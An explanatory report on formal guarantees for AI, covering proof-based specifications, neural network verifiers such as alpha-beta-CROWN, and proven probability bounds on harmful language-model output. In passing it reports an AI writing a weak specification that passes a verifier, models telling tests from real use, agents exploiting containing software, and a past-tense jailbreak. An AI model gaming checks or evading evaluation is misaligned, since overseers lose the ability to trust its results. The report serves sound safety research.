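# Whether an international consortium could repair existing AI models or build successors with formal guarantees

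## The two options and what a formal guarantee is

An AI consortium is a group of states, usually with companies and universities, that jointly fund and control one AI project. Cost is one reason to form one. Developing a leading AI system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment by more than 100 independent experts. If costs keep growing about 3.5-fold a year, the largest training runs will pass $1 billion by 2027. Some states have begun to pool money. In September 2026, LawZero, a non-profit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded to develop safe-by-design AI, secured C$300 million from the Canadian and German governments, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*.

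A consortium with money, chips and researchers can repair existing models, meaning the large language models in use in 2026, by changing them or limiting what they can do. Or it can build successors, which are systems designed differently so that people can prove important properties of them. In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) included both in the work of their proposed laboratory: "development of new architectures and ways to bound existing AI systems". They preferred new architectures, arguing that safety should be part of the design from the start and works poorly as a later patch. They also conceded that safer designs may carry a "safety tax", because the more capable and less safe system tends to win in a competitive market. Repair may avoid much of this disadvantage, since the models exist and people already use them. But repaired models would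 still have whatever makes them hard to check, which comes from how developers make them.

### How training produces a language model

A large language model is a neural network, a long calculation in many layers that turns a stretch of text into a probability for each word that might come next. The result depends on numbers called weights, and a large model has billions or trillions of them.

Developers set the weights in two main stages. In pre-training, they feed the network an enormous amount of text, much of it from the internet. At each point the network assigns probabilities to the possible next words, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the word that actually follows more probable. Tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips repeat this step for weeks or months. In post-training, developers may train the network further on selected examples or use reinforcement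 learning, which adjusts the weights by rewarding good answers and penalising bad ones. The reward can come from human preferences or, in mathematics and programming, from an automatic check that the answer is right. Developers then place the model inside ordinary software, with a chat window, filters and tools.

Nobody at any stage writes the rules that the model follows. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has pointed out that a food-delivery app lets a customer tip the driver because a human programmed it to. When a language model summarises a financial document, nobody can say precisely why it chose one word over another. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how researchers looked inside the company's model Claude as it added 36 and 59. They found two parallel calculations that nobody had programmed, one for the rough size of the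 sum and one for its last digit. When the researchers asked how it had reached 95, Claude's answer described the schoolbook method of carrying the one instead.

An engineer can check an ordinary program against a design document that says what each part should do. No such document exists for a language model's weights. The training objective is mathematically exact, but predicting the next word well only partly coincides with giving people accurate and helpful answers. A developer can also describe in ordinary language how a model should behave, but "be helpful" is far too vague for anyone to prove that a model satisfies it.

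The model is precisely defined. Anyone with the weights could in principle calculate the probabilities it produces for a given text, so it makes sense to look for theorems about it. The difficulty is finding a statement worth proving and a proof that people or computers can complete. Mature safety-critical industries often have to meet numerical reliability thresholds, but according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantifiable assurances that an AI system will avoid specific harmful behaviour.

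### Specification, assumptions and proof

A formal guarantee is a mathematical proof that, under stated assumptions, a system meets a written specification. A program that sorts a list of numbers is a simple example that can illustrate the specification, the assumptions and the proof.

The specification is a precise statement of what the system must or must not do. For sorting, the one in Software Foundations' *Insertion Sort*, a chapter of an online textbook on machine-checked proof, has two conditions. For every list *a*:

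- the output *sort(a)* is in order, so that no item is larger than the one after it;
- *sort(a)* is a permutation of *a*, meaning that it contains the same items, each the same number of times.

The chapter's program, insertion sort, starts with an empty list and inserts the items one by one, each in front of the first item that is at least as large. The proof relies on the fact that inserting an item into an ordered list keeps the list in order and adds only that item. Since the empty list is in order, the list is still in order after the last insertion, and no item is missing. This form of argument, mathematical induction, covers lists of every length, which would be impossible to do by testing them all.

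A proof assistant, such as Lean, Isabelle or the textbook's choice, Coq, is software that checks every step of such an argument mechanically. A reader therefore doesn't have to trust whoever wrote the proof, human or machine, but does have to accept its assumptions. Here the assumptions are that the items are natural numbers, the proof assistant works correctly, and the computer runs the program correctly. The theorem also covers only what is in the specification. For instance, it sets no limit on running time, and insertion sort is slow on long lists.

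Suppose the specification omits the condition about keeping the same items. A program that always returns an empty list will then pass, because an empty list is trivially in order. The proof takes about a line and every step is correct, so the proof assistant accepts it, but the program is useless. Princeton University's *Insertion Sort*, an earlier edition of the same chapter, says that a programmer can prove that a program satisfies its specification, "but you can't prove that you have the right specification". The chapter partly addresses this problem by defining "in order" a second way, comparing any two items in the list instead of only neighbours, and proving that the two definitions agree. Agreement raises confidence, but both definitions could still miss what the user wanted.

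Such gaps occur in practice. In a case from *VeriContest* (2026), a set of competitive-programming problems for testing AI-written proofs, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a specification and a program for searching an ordered list. The program passed the verifier and every functional test, but the specification required only that the answer have two entries, regardless of the list or the number being searched for. GPT-5.5 wrote a much stronger specification for the task but failed to complete the proof. In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) inspected by hand a random sample of AI-written programs that had passed a proof checker. They judged roughly 9% of the specifications too weak and another 15% poor translations of the original problem.

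These were short programming exercises, each with a known right answer to compare against. A requirement such as "never helps anyone to build a weapon" cannot be defined in two lines. According to *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a workshop for researchers funded by the US National Science Foundation, formal verification often cannot handle properties that depend on meaning because they typically have no analytical form.

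### Four kinds of assurance

Even with a good specification, the evidence people offer that a system meets it varies greatly in strength. One example is the evidence for a claim that a system never produces a certain bad output.

A worst-case proof shows that the bad output cannot occur for any input the assumptions allow, including inputs an attacker has picked, as long as those assumptions hold. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes formal verification as "a 100% guarantee given specified assumptions". Such proofs are hard to obtain for large systems and often need assumptions about the environment that are difficult to justify.

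A probabilistic bound is a proven upper limit on how often the failure happens. In the simplest version, a system fails on an unknown share *p* of the inputs from some source, and testers draw *n* inputs at random from that source and see no failure. The probability of this is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. If *p* were greater than about 3/*n*, that probability would be below 5%, so the testers can state with 95% confidence that *p* is at most about 3/*n*. After 3,000 trials without a failure, the limit is about one failure in a thousand.

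A service that answers a million questions a day could stay within that limit and still fail a thousand times daily. The bound also holds only if the inputs in real use come from the same source as the inputs in the trial, and *Science of Safe AI* points out that this may not be true in practice. The bound gives no assurance against someone who searches for inputs that cause failures, because that person is not choosing inputs at random.

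Some theorems show only that the error shrinks to zero as data or computation grows without limit. Such a theorem can show that a design is aimed at the right target, and can rule out designs that would stay wrong forever, but it gives no error figure for any system that could be built. For example, an error rate of 1/*n* tends to zero as the number of examples *n* grows, but so does one that stays at 100% for the first trillion examples before it starts to fall. Conclusions about a real system require a further result on how fast the error shrinks.

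*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) concerns a system that estimates how likely statements are to be true. Ideally, its estimates would match a Bayesian posterior, the set of probabilities that follow from some starting beliefs and a body of data. The actual network approximates this ideal only as well as its computing power permits, and even the ideal can be wrong if there is too little data or the starting beliefs are bad.

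Test evidence comes from trying the system on cases testers chose. It supports a conclusion about those cases and a reasonable guess about similar ones. If the testers had picked the inputs for the 3,000 trials above by hand instead of drawing them at random, the trials would count as test evidence and yield no bound.

TimSort is the default sorting routine in Java, Android and Python, and de Gouw and de Boer put the number of computers, cloud services and phones that use it well into the billions. When researchers tried to prove the Java version correct, they found a bug that makes it crash, described in *OpenJDK's Java.utils.Collection.sort() Is Broken* (2015). The crash happens only on large inputs in a particular order, according to CWI, the Dutch research institute where they did the work, and an earlier attempt to fix the bug had failed.

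Testing is even less informative for language models. Rephrasing a harmful request in the past tense has been enough to get around some models' safety training. Models also distinguish tests from real use more often than they used to, and when they can, good behaviour in a test is weak evidence of how they will behave in real use.

### What a guarantee can be about

The word "verified" is also ambiguous about its object. Suppose that a company uses a language model to write sorting programs.

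A guarantee about the weights would be a theorem about what the network computes, for example that the model writes a correct program for every request of a certain form. Verification tools can check much simpler statements about small networks, such as the ACAS Xu family, which researchers designed to prevent mid-air collisions between drones and other aircraft. According to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, the methods of 2025 could not provide strong assurance of this kind for the behaviour of the most advanced AI systems.

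A guarantee about the software around a model limits the consequences of the model's behaviour but not the behaviour itself. For example, it can ensure that a program the model writes cannot read files outside one folder, though the program may still be bad. *GraphFlow* (2026) describes an architecture for building automated workflows. Its guarantees cover the workflow, relative to a written specification, and it explicitly treats external systems, AI and human decisions as assumptions. Such limits are worth having because AI agents might try to exploit weaknesses in the software that contains them. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) argues that verifying even part of that software substantially reduces their opportunities to do so.

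A guarantee about an artefact concerns a particular thing that the model has produced: this program sorts. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) gives an exact form. Let a checker *V* examine an input *i* and an output *o*, and let *S(i, o)* mean that the output meets the specification for that input. The checker is sound if

*V(i, o)* = accept implies *S(i, o)*.

A sound checker accepts only outputs that meet the specification, however unreliable the model that wrote them. It may also reject outputs that meet the specification. Even a checker that rejected everything would be sound, so the guarantee does not ensure that the user ever receives a program.

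A consortium could prove properties of surrounding software or of artefacts without altering or understanding an existing model's weights. A proof about how an AI system's actions affect people or machines also needs a mathematical description of the system's surroundings. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) therefore introduced an approach that combines a world model, a specification and a verifier.

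### Questions for any proposal

Anyone comparing proposals for dependable AI can put the same six questions to each:

1. What exactly does the proof or test establish?
2. Which object does it concern: weights, surrounding software or an artefact?
3. Which assumptions does it need?
4. How large a system has it covered?
5. What does it cost, in money, computation or lost performance?
6. When could it be ready?

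The TimSort proof shows how modest a formal guarantee can be. The researchers proved that their corrected version is free of the crash they had found, but not that it sorts correctly. The proof covers the code of a single library routine and assumes that KeY, their verification tool, represents Java's behaviour correctly. It took more than two million inference steps, and Frank de Boer, who headed the formal methods group at CWI, called it one of the hardest correctness proofs ever for an existing Java library. The proof was completed in 2015, thirteen years after Tim Peters designed the algorithm, and concerned human-written code that other people could read.

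## Proving properties of small neural networks: from aircraft collision avoidance to the 2026 competition

Neural network verification means proving a statement about every output a network can produce for a given range of inputs. Such a proof applies to the network's actual weights, so it is the most direct formal guarantee a consortium could seek for an existing model. The standard example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones.

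### The ACAS Xu networks

ACAS Xu uses measurements of a drone and a nearby aircraft, the intruder, to recommend one of five actions. The drone can keep its course, which engineers call "clear of conflict", or turn left or right at a weak or a strong rate. An early version looked up the answer in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which was worryingly large for certified aircraft hardware. Developers then trained 45 small neural networks that could replace the table and needed less than 3 megabytes. Each network has five inputs (a distance, two angles and two speeds) and five outputs, which are scores for the five actions, with the lowest score marking the best action. Each network also has 300 units, arranged in six layers between the inputs and outputs.

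A unit multiplies each value from the previous layer by a weight and adds up the results. If the total *z* is positive, the unit is "on" and outputs *z*. Otherwise it is "off" and outputs zero. Researchers call this a rectified linear unit, or ReLU, and write its output as max(0, *z*).

Earlier certification work on the system included 1.5 million simulated encounters. But a network accepts a continuous range of inputs, so it can still make errors on inputs between the tested ones. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) described a program that can check a property across a whole range of inputs, and used it to check ten properties of the networks. For example, they proved that one network always recommends a strong right turn when an intruder is near and approaching from the left.

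The proofs were slow. One property requires that the answer is never "clear of conflict" in certain encounters with an intruder directly ahead, and Reluplex took about three and a half hours to prove it for 42 networks. A property about distant, slower intruders took more than four and a half days to prove for 41 networks, and Reluplex ran out of time on the other four. It also ran out of time trying to prove that large vertical separation never leads to a strong turn, which the researchers checked for only one network. In another case, Reluplex found an input for which a network's advice disagreed with the original table. The developers planned to correct this error by retraining.

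Even here, it was hard to specify what the networks should do. One property required that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-scoring action when the intruder is far away and slow. Reluplex found violations in 35 networks, but the property turned out to be too strict. The researchers later decided that the behaviour was acceptable, because the networks are biased towards repeating their previous advice. None of the ten properties states that a drone following the advice will avoid a collision. Proving that would also require a mathematical description of how the aircraft move, which Katz and colleagues left for future work.

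### An example with two units

A network with two inputs and two units is enough to show why the proofs took so long. Let *x*<sub>1</sub> and *x*<sub>2</sub> each lie between −1 and 1, and let

*A* = max(0, *x*<sub>1</sub> + *x*<sub>2</sub>), *B* = max(0, *x*<sub>1</sub> − *x*<sub>2</sub>), *y* = *A* + *B*.

Suppose the specification is *y* ≤ 2. The checking method that needs the least computation is interval arithmetic, which tracks only the smallest and largest value each quantity could have. The sum *x*<sub>1</sub> + *x*<sub>2</sub> lies between −2 and 2, so *A* lies between 0 and 2. *B* also lies between 0 and 2. Adding the two maxima gives *y* ≤ 4.

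This bound is correct but too loose to settle the question. *A* equals 2 only when *x*<sub>2</sub> is 1, and *B* equals 2 only when *x*<sub>2</sub> is −1, so they can never both be 2. Interval arithmetic does not account for this because it bounds each unit separately.

Splitting the problem into cases keeps it. Once each unit is fixed as on or off, *y* is an ordinary linear expression:

| *A* | *B* | *y* | Largest possible value |
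|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | (*x*<sub>1</sub> + *x*<sub>2</sub>) + (*x*<sub>1</sub> − *x*<sub>2</sub>) = 2*x*<sub>1</sub> | 2 |
| on | off | *x*<sub>1</sub> + *x*<sub>2</sub> | 2 |
| off | on | *x*<sub>1</sub> − *x*<sub>2</sub> | 2 |
| off | off | 0 | 0 |

The four cases cover every input, so *y* ≤ 2. No smaller limit holds, since *y* is 2 when *x*<sub>1</sub> = 1.

Two units gave 2 × 2 = 4 cases. Each further unit can double the number, so *n* units can need 2<sup>*n*</sup> cases. An ACAS Xu network has 300 units, which can mean about 10<sup>90</sup> cases, far too many to check. Reluplex avoided most of them by splitting on a unit only when it had to. Once it had split on about 10% of the units, the rest were often already fixed as on or off. Checking the property about distant intruders still took about 1.5 million splits across 41 networks.

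### Why no shortcut works for every network

Katz and colleagues also proved that the problem is NP-complete. A proposed solution to such a problem is quick to check, but nobody knows a method that solves every case quickly. Here a solution is a counterexample, an input that violates the specification, and anyone can check one by running the network once.

Their proof converts a standard hard puzzle, 3-SAT, into a question about a network. The puzzle has a list of clauses such as "*a* or *b* or not *c*", and the task is to decide whether some choice of true and false makes all of them true. Write 1 for true and 0 for false, and let *q*<sub>1</sub>, *q*<sub>2</sub> and *q*<sub>3</sub> be the three parts of a clause. A single ReLU can then evaluate the clause:

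1 − max(0, 1 − (*q*<sub>1</sub> + *q*<sub>2</sub> + *q*<sub>3</sub>)).

The result for a clause is 1 if at least one of its parts is true and 0 if none is. Adding the results for *m* clauses gives *m* only when every clause is true. Extra units keep the inputs close to 0 or 1. A fast method for deciding whether any network's output can reach a given value would therefore also solve every such puzzle quickly.

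In *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (2022), Sälzer and Lange found and repaired flaws in this argument. They showed that the problem stays hard for networks with one hidden layer and one output. An earlier version, *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021), traced the difficulty to the on/off behaviour of the units, not to the choice of input values.

NP-completeness concerns the hardest networks of a given size. Verification methods can still be fast on many useful networks, and these methods have improved greatly since 2017.

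### Linear bounds and branch-and-bound

The most successful verifier, α,β-CROWN, starts with something between interval arithmetic and full case-splitting. It encloses each unit between two straight lines. If a unit's total *z* can range from *l* (negative) to *u* (positive), then

max(0, *z*) ≤ *u*(*z* − *l*)/(*u* − *l*).

In the example *l* = −2 and *u* = 2, so the upper line is *z*/2 + 1. This gives *A* ≤ (*x*<sub>1</sub> + *x*<sub>2</sub>)/2 + 1 and *B* ≤ (*x*<sub>1</sub> − *x*<sub>2</sub>)/2 + 1. When the two are added, *x*<sub>2</sub> cancels out:

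*y* ≤ *x*<sub>1</sub> + 2 ≤ 3.

Linear bounds thus improve the limit from 4 to 3 without any splitting. In a deep network, the verifier works backwards from the output, replacing the units with lines layer by layer until it has a linear bound in terms of the inputs. The calculation is mostly matrix multiplication, which graphics processors (GPUs) do very fast.

Any slope α between 0 and 1 is valid for the lower line because α*z* never exceeds max(0, *z*), so a poor choice of slope makes the bound looser but never false. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) explains that the verifier adjusts α separately for each unit to tighten the final bound.

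If the bound is still too loose, the verifier turns to branch-and-bound. It splits the problem in two, calculates new bounds for both halves, and goes on splitting only where the bounds fail to settle the matter. In the example it might split on *A*:

- If *A* is off, *y* = *B* ≤ (*x*<sub>1</sub> − *x*<sub>2</sub>)/2 + 1 ≤ 2. This half is finished, and nobody needs to ask whether *B* is on or off.
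- If *A* is on, the linear bound is still 3. The verifier splits again on *B* and gets 2 in both cases.

The proof needs three final cases instead of four. In a large network, one good bound can remove an enormous number of cases. The search tree can still grow exponentially. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) describes how heavily verifiers rely on rules of thumb to choose splits and discard impossible branches. For networks with only a few inputs, a verifier can split the range of inputs instead of the units.

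Splitting on a unit adds a fact, such as *x*<sub>1</sub> + *x*<sub>2</sub> ≥ 0, that simple bound propagation doesn't use. As *Closing the Loop* (2026) explains, the β in the verifier's name refers to multipliers that bring these facts into the bound. Take the case where *A* and *B* are both on, so that *y* = 2*x*<sub>1</sub>. Over the whole square of inputs, 2*x*<sub>1</sub> can be as low as −2, although *y* is obviously never negative. Since *x*<sub>1</sub> + *x*<sub>2</sub> and *x*<sub>1</sub> − *x*<sub>2</sub> are both at least zero in this case, subtracting positive multiples of them can only lower the expression. The minimum of

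2*x*<sub>1</sub> − β<sub>1</sub>(*x*<sub>1</sub> + *x*<sub>2</sub>) − β<sub>2</sub>(*x*<sub>1</sub> − *x*<sub>2</sub>)

is therefore a valid lower bound on *y*. With both multipliers equal to 1 the expression is zero everywhere, which proves *y* ≥ 0. The verifier searches for good values of α and β together, and does so for thousands of cases in parallel.

### The 2026 competition

Developers of verifiers have compared their programs every year since 2020 at the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP). *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of 13 tools. Teams submitted eight the year before, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025).

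Each problem in the competition consists of a network, a specification and a time limit. The tool must prove the specification or find a counterexample. It earns 10 points for a correct answer, earns nothing for no answer, and loses 150 points for a wrong one. The organisers rescale the points so that each set of problems counts equally. All tools ran on rented cloud computers of similar cost, and the largest GPU on offer had 24 gigabytes of memory. The time limits for the 3,373 problems of the main track added up to about 132 hours.

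α,β-CROWN won, as it had in 2025. It solved 3,164 of the main-track problems, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Two researchers at Stony Brook University had made it in two months with Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, so a consortium would probably not need many years of work by specialists to build a good verifier.

Three tools solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems within the limit of 116 seconds per problem. α,β-CROWN solved many of them in about two seconds each. In 2017, Reluplex spent an average of more than two and a half hours per network on the property about distant intruders.

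The figure of 94% depends on the mixture of problems. Almost a third of them concern two tiny sentence classifiers, and without those the winner's share is 91%. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that uses linear bounds but no branching, solved 46%. The results also vary a great deal from one kind of network to another:

| Problems | Weights in each network | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|
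| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
| Sentence classifiers (safeNLP) | 4,000 | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| Large image classifier (VGGNet16) | 138 million | 18 of 18 |
| Image classifiers with 100 categories (CIFAR-100) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 160 of 200 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 36 of 45 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 of 200 |

VGGNet16 is the largest network in the competition. The 18 proofs about it show that certain small changes to particular images, some to a single pixel and some to the whole image, cannot alter the category the network assigns. Researchers call this property local robustness. The proofs do not cover other images or establish that the original category was right.

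The vision transformers are nearly 2,000 times smaller but were much harder to verify. Transformers, which are also the basis of large language models, multiply pairs of values that both depend on the input. They also use smooth functions, which a verifier cannot split into two straight pieces as it can a ReLU. The people who set these problems had already made the networks easier to verify by cutting them to two or three layers and replacing one of the usual components. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems. That result deserves caution because the setters had removed most problems with a known counterexample, so the set may not expose false proofs. ACT received ten penalties for wrong answers on other sets.

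For the traffic signs, all 36 solutions were counterexamples. No tool proved a single property of those networks.

Even the winner received one penalty, on a set of problems with deliberately hidden counterexamples, and the fourth-placed tool, NeuralSAT, received 94. A verifier is a complicated program that can have bugs, and in the competition nobody checks its proofs step by step as a proof assistant would. The organisers hope to require checkable proofs eventually.

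### Rounding

A proof about a network's mathematical description can also fail to hold for the network as it runs on a computer. Verifiers usually treat weights and values as real numbers with unlimited precision. Computers store a limited number of digits and round after each step, so the result can depend on the order of the steps. For example, a machine that keeps three significant digits calculates 1,000 + 4 as 1,000, and subtracting 1,000 then leaves 0. If it subtracts 1,000 from 1,000 first and then adds 4, it gets 4.

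Different chips and software libraries add up the same numbers in different orders. According to *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025), verifiers that researchers describe as sound are sound only for the full-precision network, so their proofs may not hold for the deployed one. Reluplex had a related weakness because it used rounded numbers in its own calculations for speed. Katz and colleagues monitored the accumulated error but could not guarantee that it was harmless.

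The competition's earlier rules accepted counterexamples that violated the specification only within a small tolerance. One tool could prove a property while another found a "counterexample" to it, and both answers would count as correct. Under the 2026 rules, the input must meet the specification exactly, and the organisers calculate the output themselves with a fixed version of the software. If that output is a violation only when they allow an error of 0.0001, the tool that submitted the counterexample still gets its points, but the result doesn't count against a tool that reported a proof. Ladner and colleagues call the rule a compromise because their reference calculation is also rounded, and borderline results can still depend on how it is run.

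Rounding is easier to handle than exponential growth. The French verifier PyRAT already accounts for rounding when it runs on ordinary processors, and a specification can include a safety margin larger than any possible rounding error. However, the guarantee then has to specify the hardware and software as well as the weights, and it may no longer hold if an operator changes the hardware or software.

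### Spreading the work over several processors

A consortium would have far more hardware than one rented GPU. In June 2026 Vorobyov and Ilyushin adapted two techniques used to train large models so that a single verification could run on several GPUs. They tested both techniques on two GPUs.

In tensor parallelism, each GPU stores and processes part of every layer. The largest layer the researchers tried had 262,144 × 4,096 weights, about 1.07 billion, and the memory needed on each GPU fell by almost exactly half. They were testing memory use while calculating bounds and did not prove a useful property of the network. The method falls back on interval arithmetic inside deeper networks. For a six-layer network that reads handwritten digits, the resulting bounds were still valid but too loose to be useful, differing from the single-GPU bounds by more than 700.

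Their other technique divides only the storage of the weights among GPUs and reassembles each layer when the calculation reaches it. The bounds are identical to those from a single GPU, and peak memory falls by 34% to 39% for wide networks. But once branch-and-bound begins, the weights take up little of the memory. One network had about 1.5 megabytes of weights, while the adjustable slopes α for all its cases took up about 1.5 gigabytes. Dividing the weights saved no memory in that case, and the researchers say the next step is to divide the slopes.

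### The distance to frontier models

A model with a trillion weights would be about 7,000 times the size of VGGNet16 and about 13 million times the size of the competition's vision transformers. Those ratios are only a rough guide to difficulty, since VGGNet16 was easier to verify than the much smaller transformers. Difficulty depends less on the number of weights than on the number of units that could be either on or off, the type of unit, and the range of inputs. All three make language models harder to verify. They are transformers, and a useful guarantee would have to cover a vast variety of texts instead of small changes to one image.

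Buying more computing power would help less than one might expect. If each additional split doubles the work, a million times as much computing power allows only about 20 more splits, because 2<sup>20</sup> is roughly a million. Better bounds have helped far more, cutting verification times on ACAS Xu from hours to seconds, and a consortium could reasonably fund research on them. Still, nothing in the 2026 results suggests that complete verification of a frontier model's weights is close.

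Even if a consortium had a verifier that could check any property of any network in a second, it would still have to specify the property formally. For ACAS Xu, the properties are inequalities about distances, angles and scores, but nobody has such a formula for "harmless" or "helpful".

The sentence classifiers in the competition show what researchers can currently do. The classifiers use two collections of sentences, one about whether a chatbot is human and one of medical questions. The researchers chose a sentence with a known label and produced variants with the same meaning, for instance by changing characters or words. A separate language model turned each variant into a list of 30 numbers, which can be treated as a point in 30-dimensional space. The researchers then drew the smallest box containing those points. The specification requires a small network with 128 hidden units to give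 every point in the box the original sentence's label.

α,β-CROWN answered all 1,080 questions of this kind, proving 418 and finding counterexamples to 662. A proof means that the small classifier is right throughout the box. It does not mean that every sentence with the same meaning falls inside, since someone may find a wording that the researchers didn't think of. Conversely, a counterexample may be a point that corresponds to no sentence at all. People still decide what counts as a dangerous medical question when they label the examples, and the proof takes their labels for granted. A verified classifier of this sort could serve as a filter in front of a larger model, but it would leave the larger model's own behaviour unproved.

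More computing power and better algorithms could reduce the problem of size but not the problem of specification. Progress on specifications would be useful even if frontier models remain too large to verify, because the same specifications could apply to filters, other surrounding software or a differently designed successor. Researchers can also try to prove narrower statements about language models themselves, such as a limit on how likely a particular output is.

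### What Rice's theorem does and does not rule out

People sometimes argue that verifying AI is impossible in principle because of a theorem that the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. The theorem concerns what a program does rather than how its code is written. If some programs have a property of this kind and others lack it, no method can decide correctly for every program whether it has that property.

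Suppose a method could always decide whether a program will ever print a certain forbidden word. Take any program *P* and write a new one that runs *P* with its output hidden, then prints the word. The new program prints the word if and only if *P* finishes. The method would therefore reveal whether any program finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can do this for all programs.

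The theorem concerns methods that must work for any program whatsoever, so it does not prevent anyone from proving a property of one particular program, as programmers do when they verify ordinary software. It also allows a method that is never wrong but sometimes returns "unknown", as verifiers do when they run out of time.

Rice's theorem also does not apply to restricted kinds of program whose properties are easier to decide. A ReLU network always finishes after a fixed number of steps, and for specifications made of linear inequalities, branch-and-bound on the units will always reach an answer in exact arithmetic if it has enough time. The obstacle is the amount of computation required. A single reply from a language model with a limit on text length can also be checked in principle, because the number of possible inputs is finite. With 100,000 possible word pieces in each of 1,000 positions,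 there are 10<sup>5,000</sup> inputs, far too many to check one by one in practice. Rice's theorem is more relevant to an AI agent that can write and run programs of any kind without a time limit, because its behaviour includes what those programs do.

In *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, Hasan (2026) argues for a different limit. The complexity *K(x)* of a text *x* is the length of the shortest program that prints it. Hasan shows that once *n* is large enough, no fixed, sound proof system can prove both that *x* complies with a policy and that *K(x)* exceeds *n*. Otherwise, a program shorter than *n* could search through all proofs until it found such an *x* and print it, which would contradict the proof that *K(x)* exceeds *n*. Hasan concludes that no fixed verifier can certify every compliant case above some level of complexity.

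That conclusion goes further than the theorem, which shows only that the statement about complexity cannot be proved. The mathematician Gregory Chaitin had already shown this in 1974. If a policy requires outputs to have an even number of characters, a verifier can count the characters of any output, however complex. Hasan's practical advice to attach a separate proof to each output may well be good, but it doesn't depend on the broader claim.

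Engineers who build a new system have an advantage over someone who must judge every existing program. They can choose a design they know how to analyse, develop the proof along with it and discard any design they cannot prove safe. They will discard some safe designs this way and may lose performance.

Certified training applies this idea to image classifiers by including a verifier's bounds in the training objective to make the network easier to verify. Ladner and colleagues describe a network trained to withstand changes of up to 2/255 of the brightness range in every pixel. It classified 83.5% of the test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN could certify 66.0%. A network of the same design trained to withstand changes of up to 8/255 classified 57.2% correctly, and 35.5% could be certified.

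## Proven bounds on what a large language model will say

Nobody can yet prove that a large language model will never give a harmful answer, but researchers can prove limits on how likely one is. A model normally picks each word at random according to calculated probabilities, so the same prompt can get a refusal one time and a harmful answer the next. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, 313 harmful questions. The model answered 1.6% of them harmfully when it always took its most probable next word, but 74% got at least one harmful answer when the researchers drew 10,000 random answers to each question.

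### What clean samples prove

The simplest bound is the 3/*n* rule. If a model gives *n* independent answers without a failure, its failure rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. The rule works for a model of any size, and testers don't need access to the weights. But the bound is weak for a product with many users. A million answers without a failure still allow for 3,000 failures in a billion uses, and people query language models billions of times a day. To lower the bound to one failure in a billion, testers would need 3 billion answers without a failure, and a person or program would have to judge every one.

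If some answers fail, testers can use the Clopper–Pearson interval, a formula from 1934 that gives lower and upper limits on the failure rate. With no failures, the usual two-sided version gives a lower limit of zero and an upper limit of about 3.7/*n*.

### Searching the tree of possible answers

Researchers can also calculate a bound from the model's own probabilities, which makes it certain instead of 95% certain. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, developed a method of this kind for a single fixed prompt. It requires a maximum answer length and a safety check, which is any procedure that labels a text harmful or harmless. The method has three steps:

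1. Treat all possible answers as a tree in which each branch adds one token (a word or piece of a word). The model gives every branch a probability, and multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the chance of that text.
2. Follow some of the branches and run the safety check on the text so far. Once a text is harmful, every continuation also counts as harmful, so the search can stop there.
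3. Add up the probabilities of the harmful texts. The true chance of harm is at least this total, because unexplored branches can only add to it.

Suppose a model starts its answer with "First" with probability 0.05, and the next word is then forbidden with probability 0.2. The probability of this sequence is 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01, so the model has at least a 1% chance of producing a forbidden word, whatever its other possible answers contain.

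The full tree is too large to explore, so the program has to guess where the harmful texts are. Nazeri and colleagues collected 64 harmful and 64 harmless answers to the prompt and averaged the values inside the network for each group. The difference between the averages gives a direction associated with harm. The program then favours branches that are probable and close to that direction. A poor guess makes the bound lower but never false, because the program counts only the harmful texts it has found.

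They tested the method on three open models (Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B and Microsoft's Phi-4) with answers of up to 128 tokens. At each setting they compared it with ordinary sampling, allowing each method 1,000 generated tokens. The table gives the highest lower bound for each of four prompts and the upper limit from sampling at the same setting.

| Request | Model | Proven lower bound on harm | Upper limit from samples |
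|---|---|---|---|
| Ingredients of an explosive, for "peaceful purposes" | Phi-4 | 3.1 × 10<sup>−14</sup> | 28% |
| Ingredients of an explosive, for a bomb | Llama-3.2-3B | 6.0 × 10<sup>−7</sup> | 4.9% |
| Software for breaking into a neighbour's Wi-Fi | Llama-3.2-3B | 4.3 × 10<sup>−8</sup> | 9.2% |
| Ways to rob a bank | Llama-3.2-3B | 1.3 × 10<sup>−6</sup> | 10% |

These bounds are very loose. Even for the bank robbery, the upper limit is about 75,000 times the lower one. The upper limits are high mainly because 1,000 tokens make up only a few answers. For 11 clean answers, the formula gives an upper limit of 28%. Testers could draw many more samples, since each experiment, with all its settings, took about an hour on one H100 GPU.

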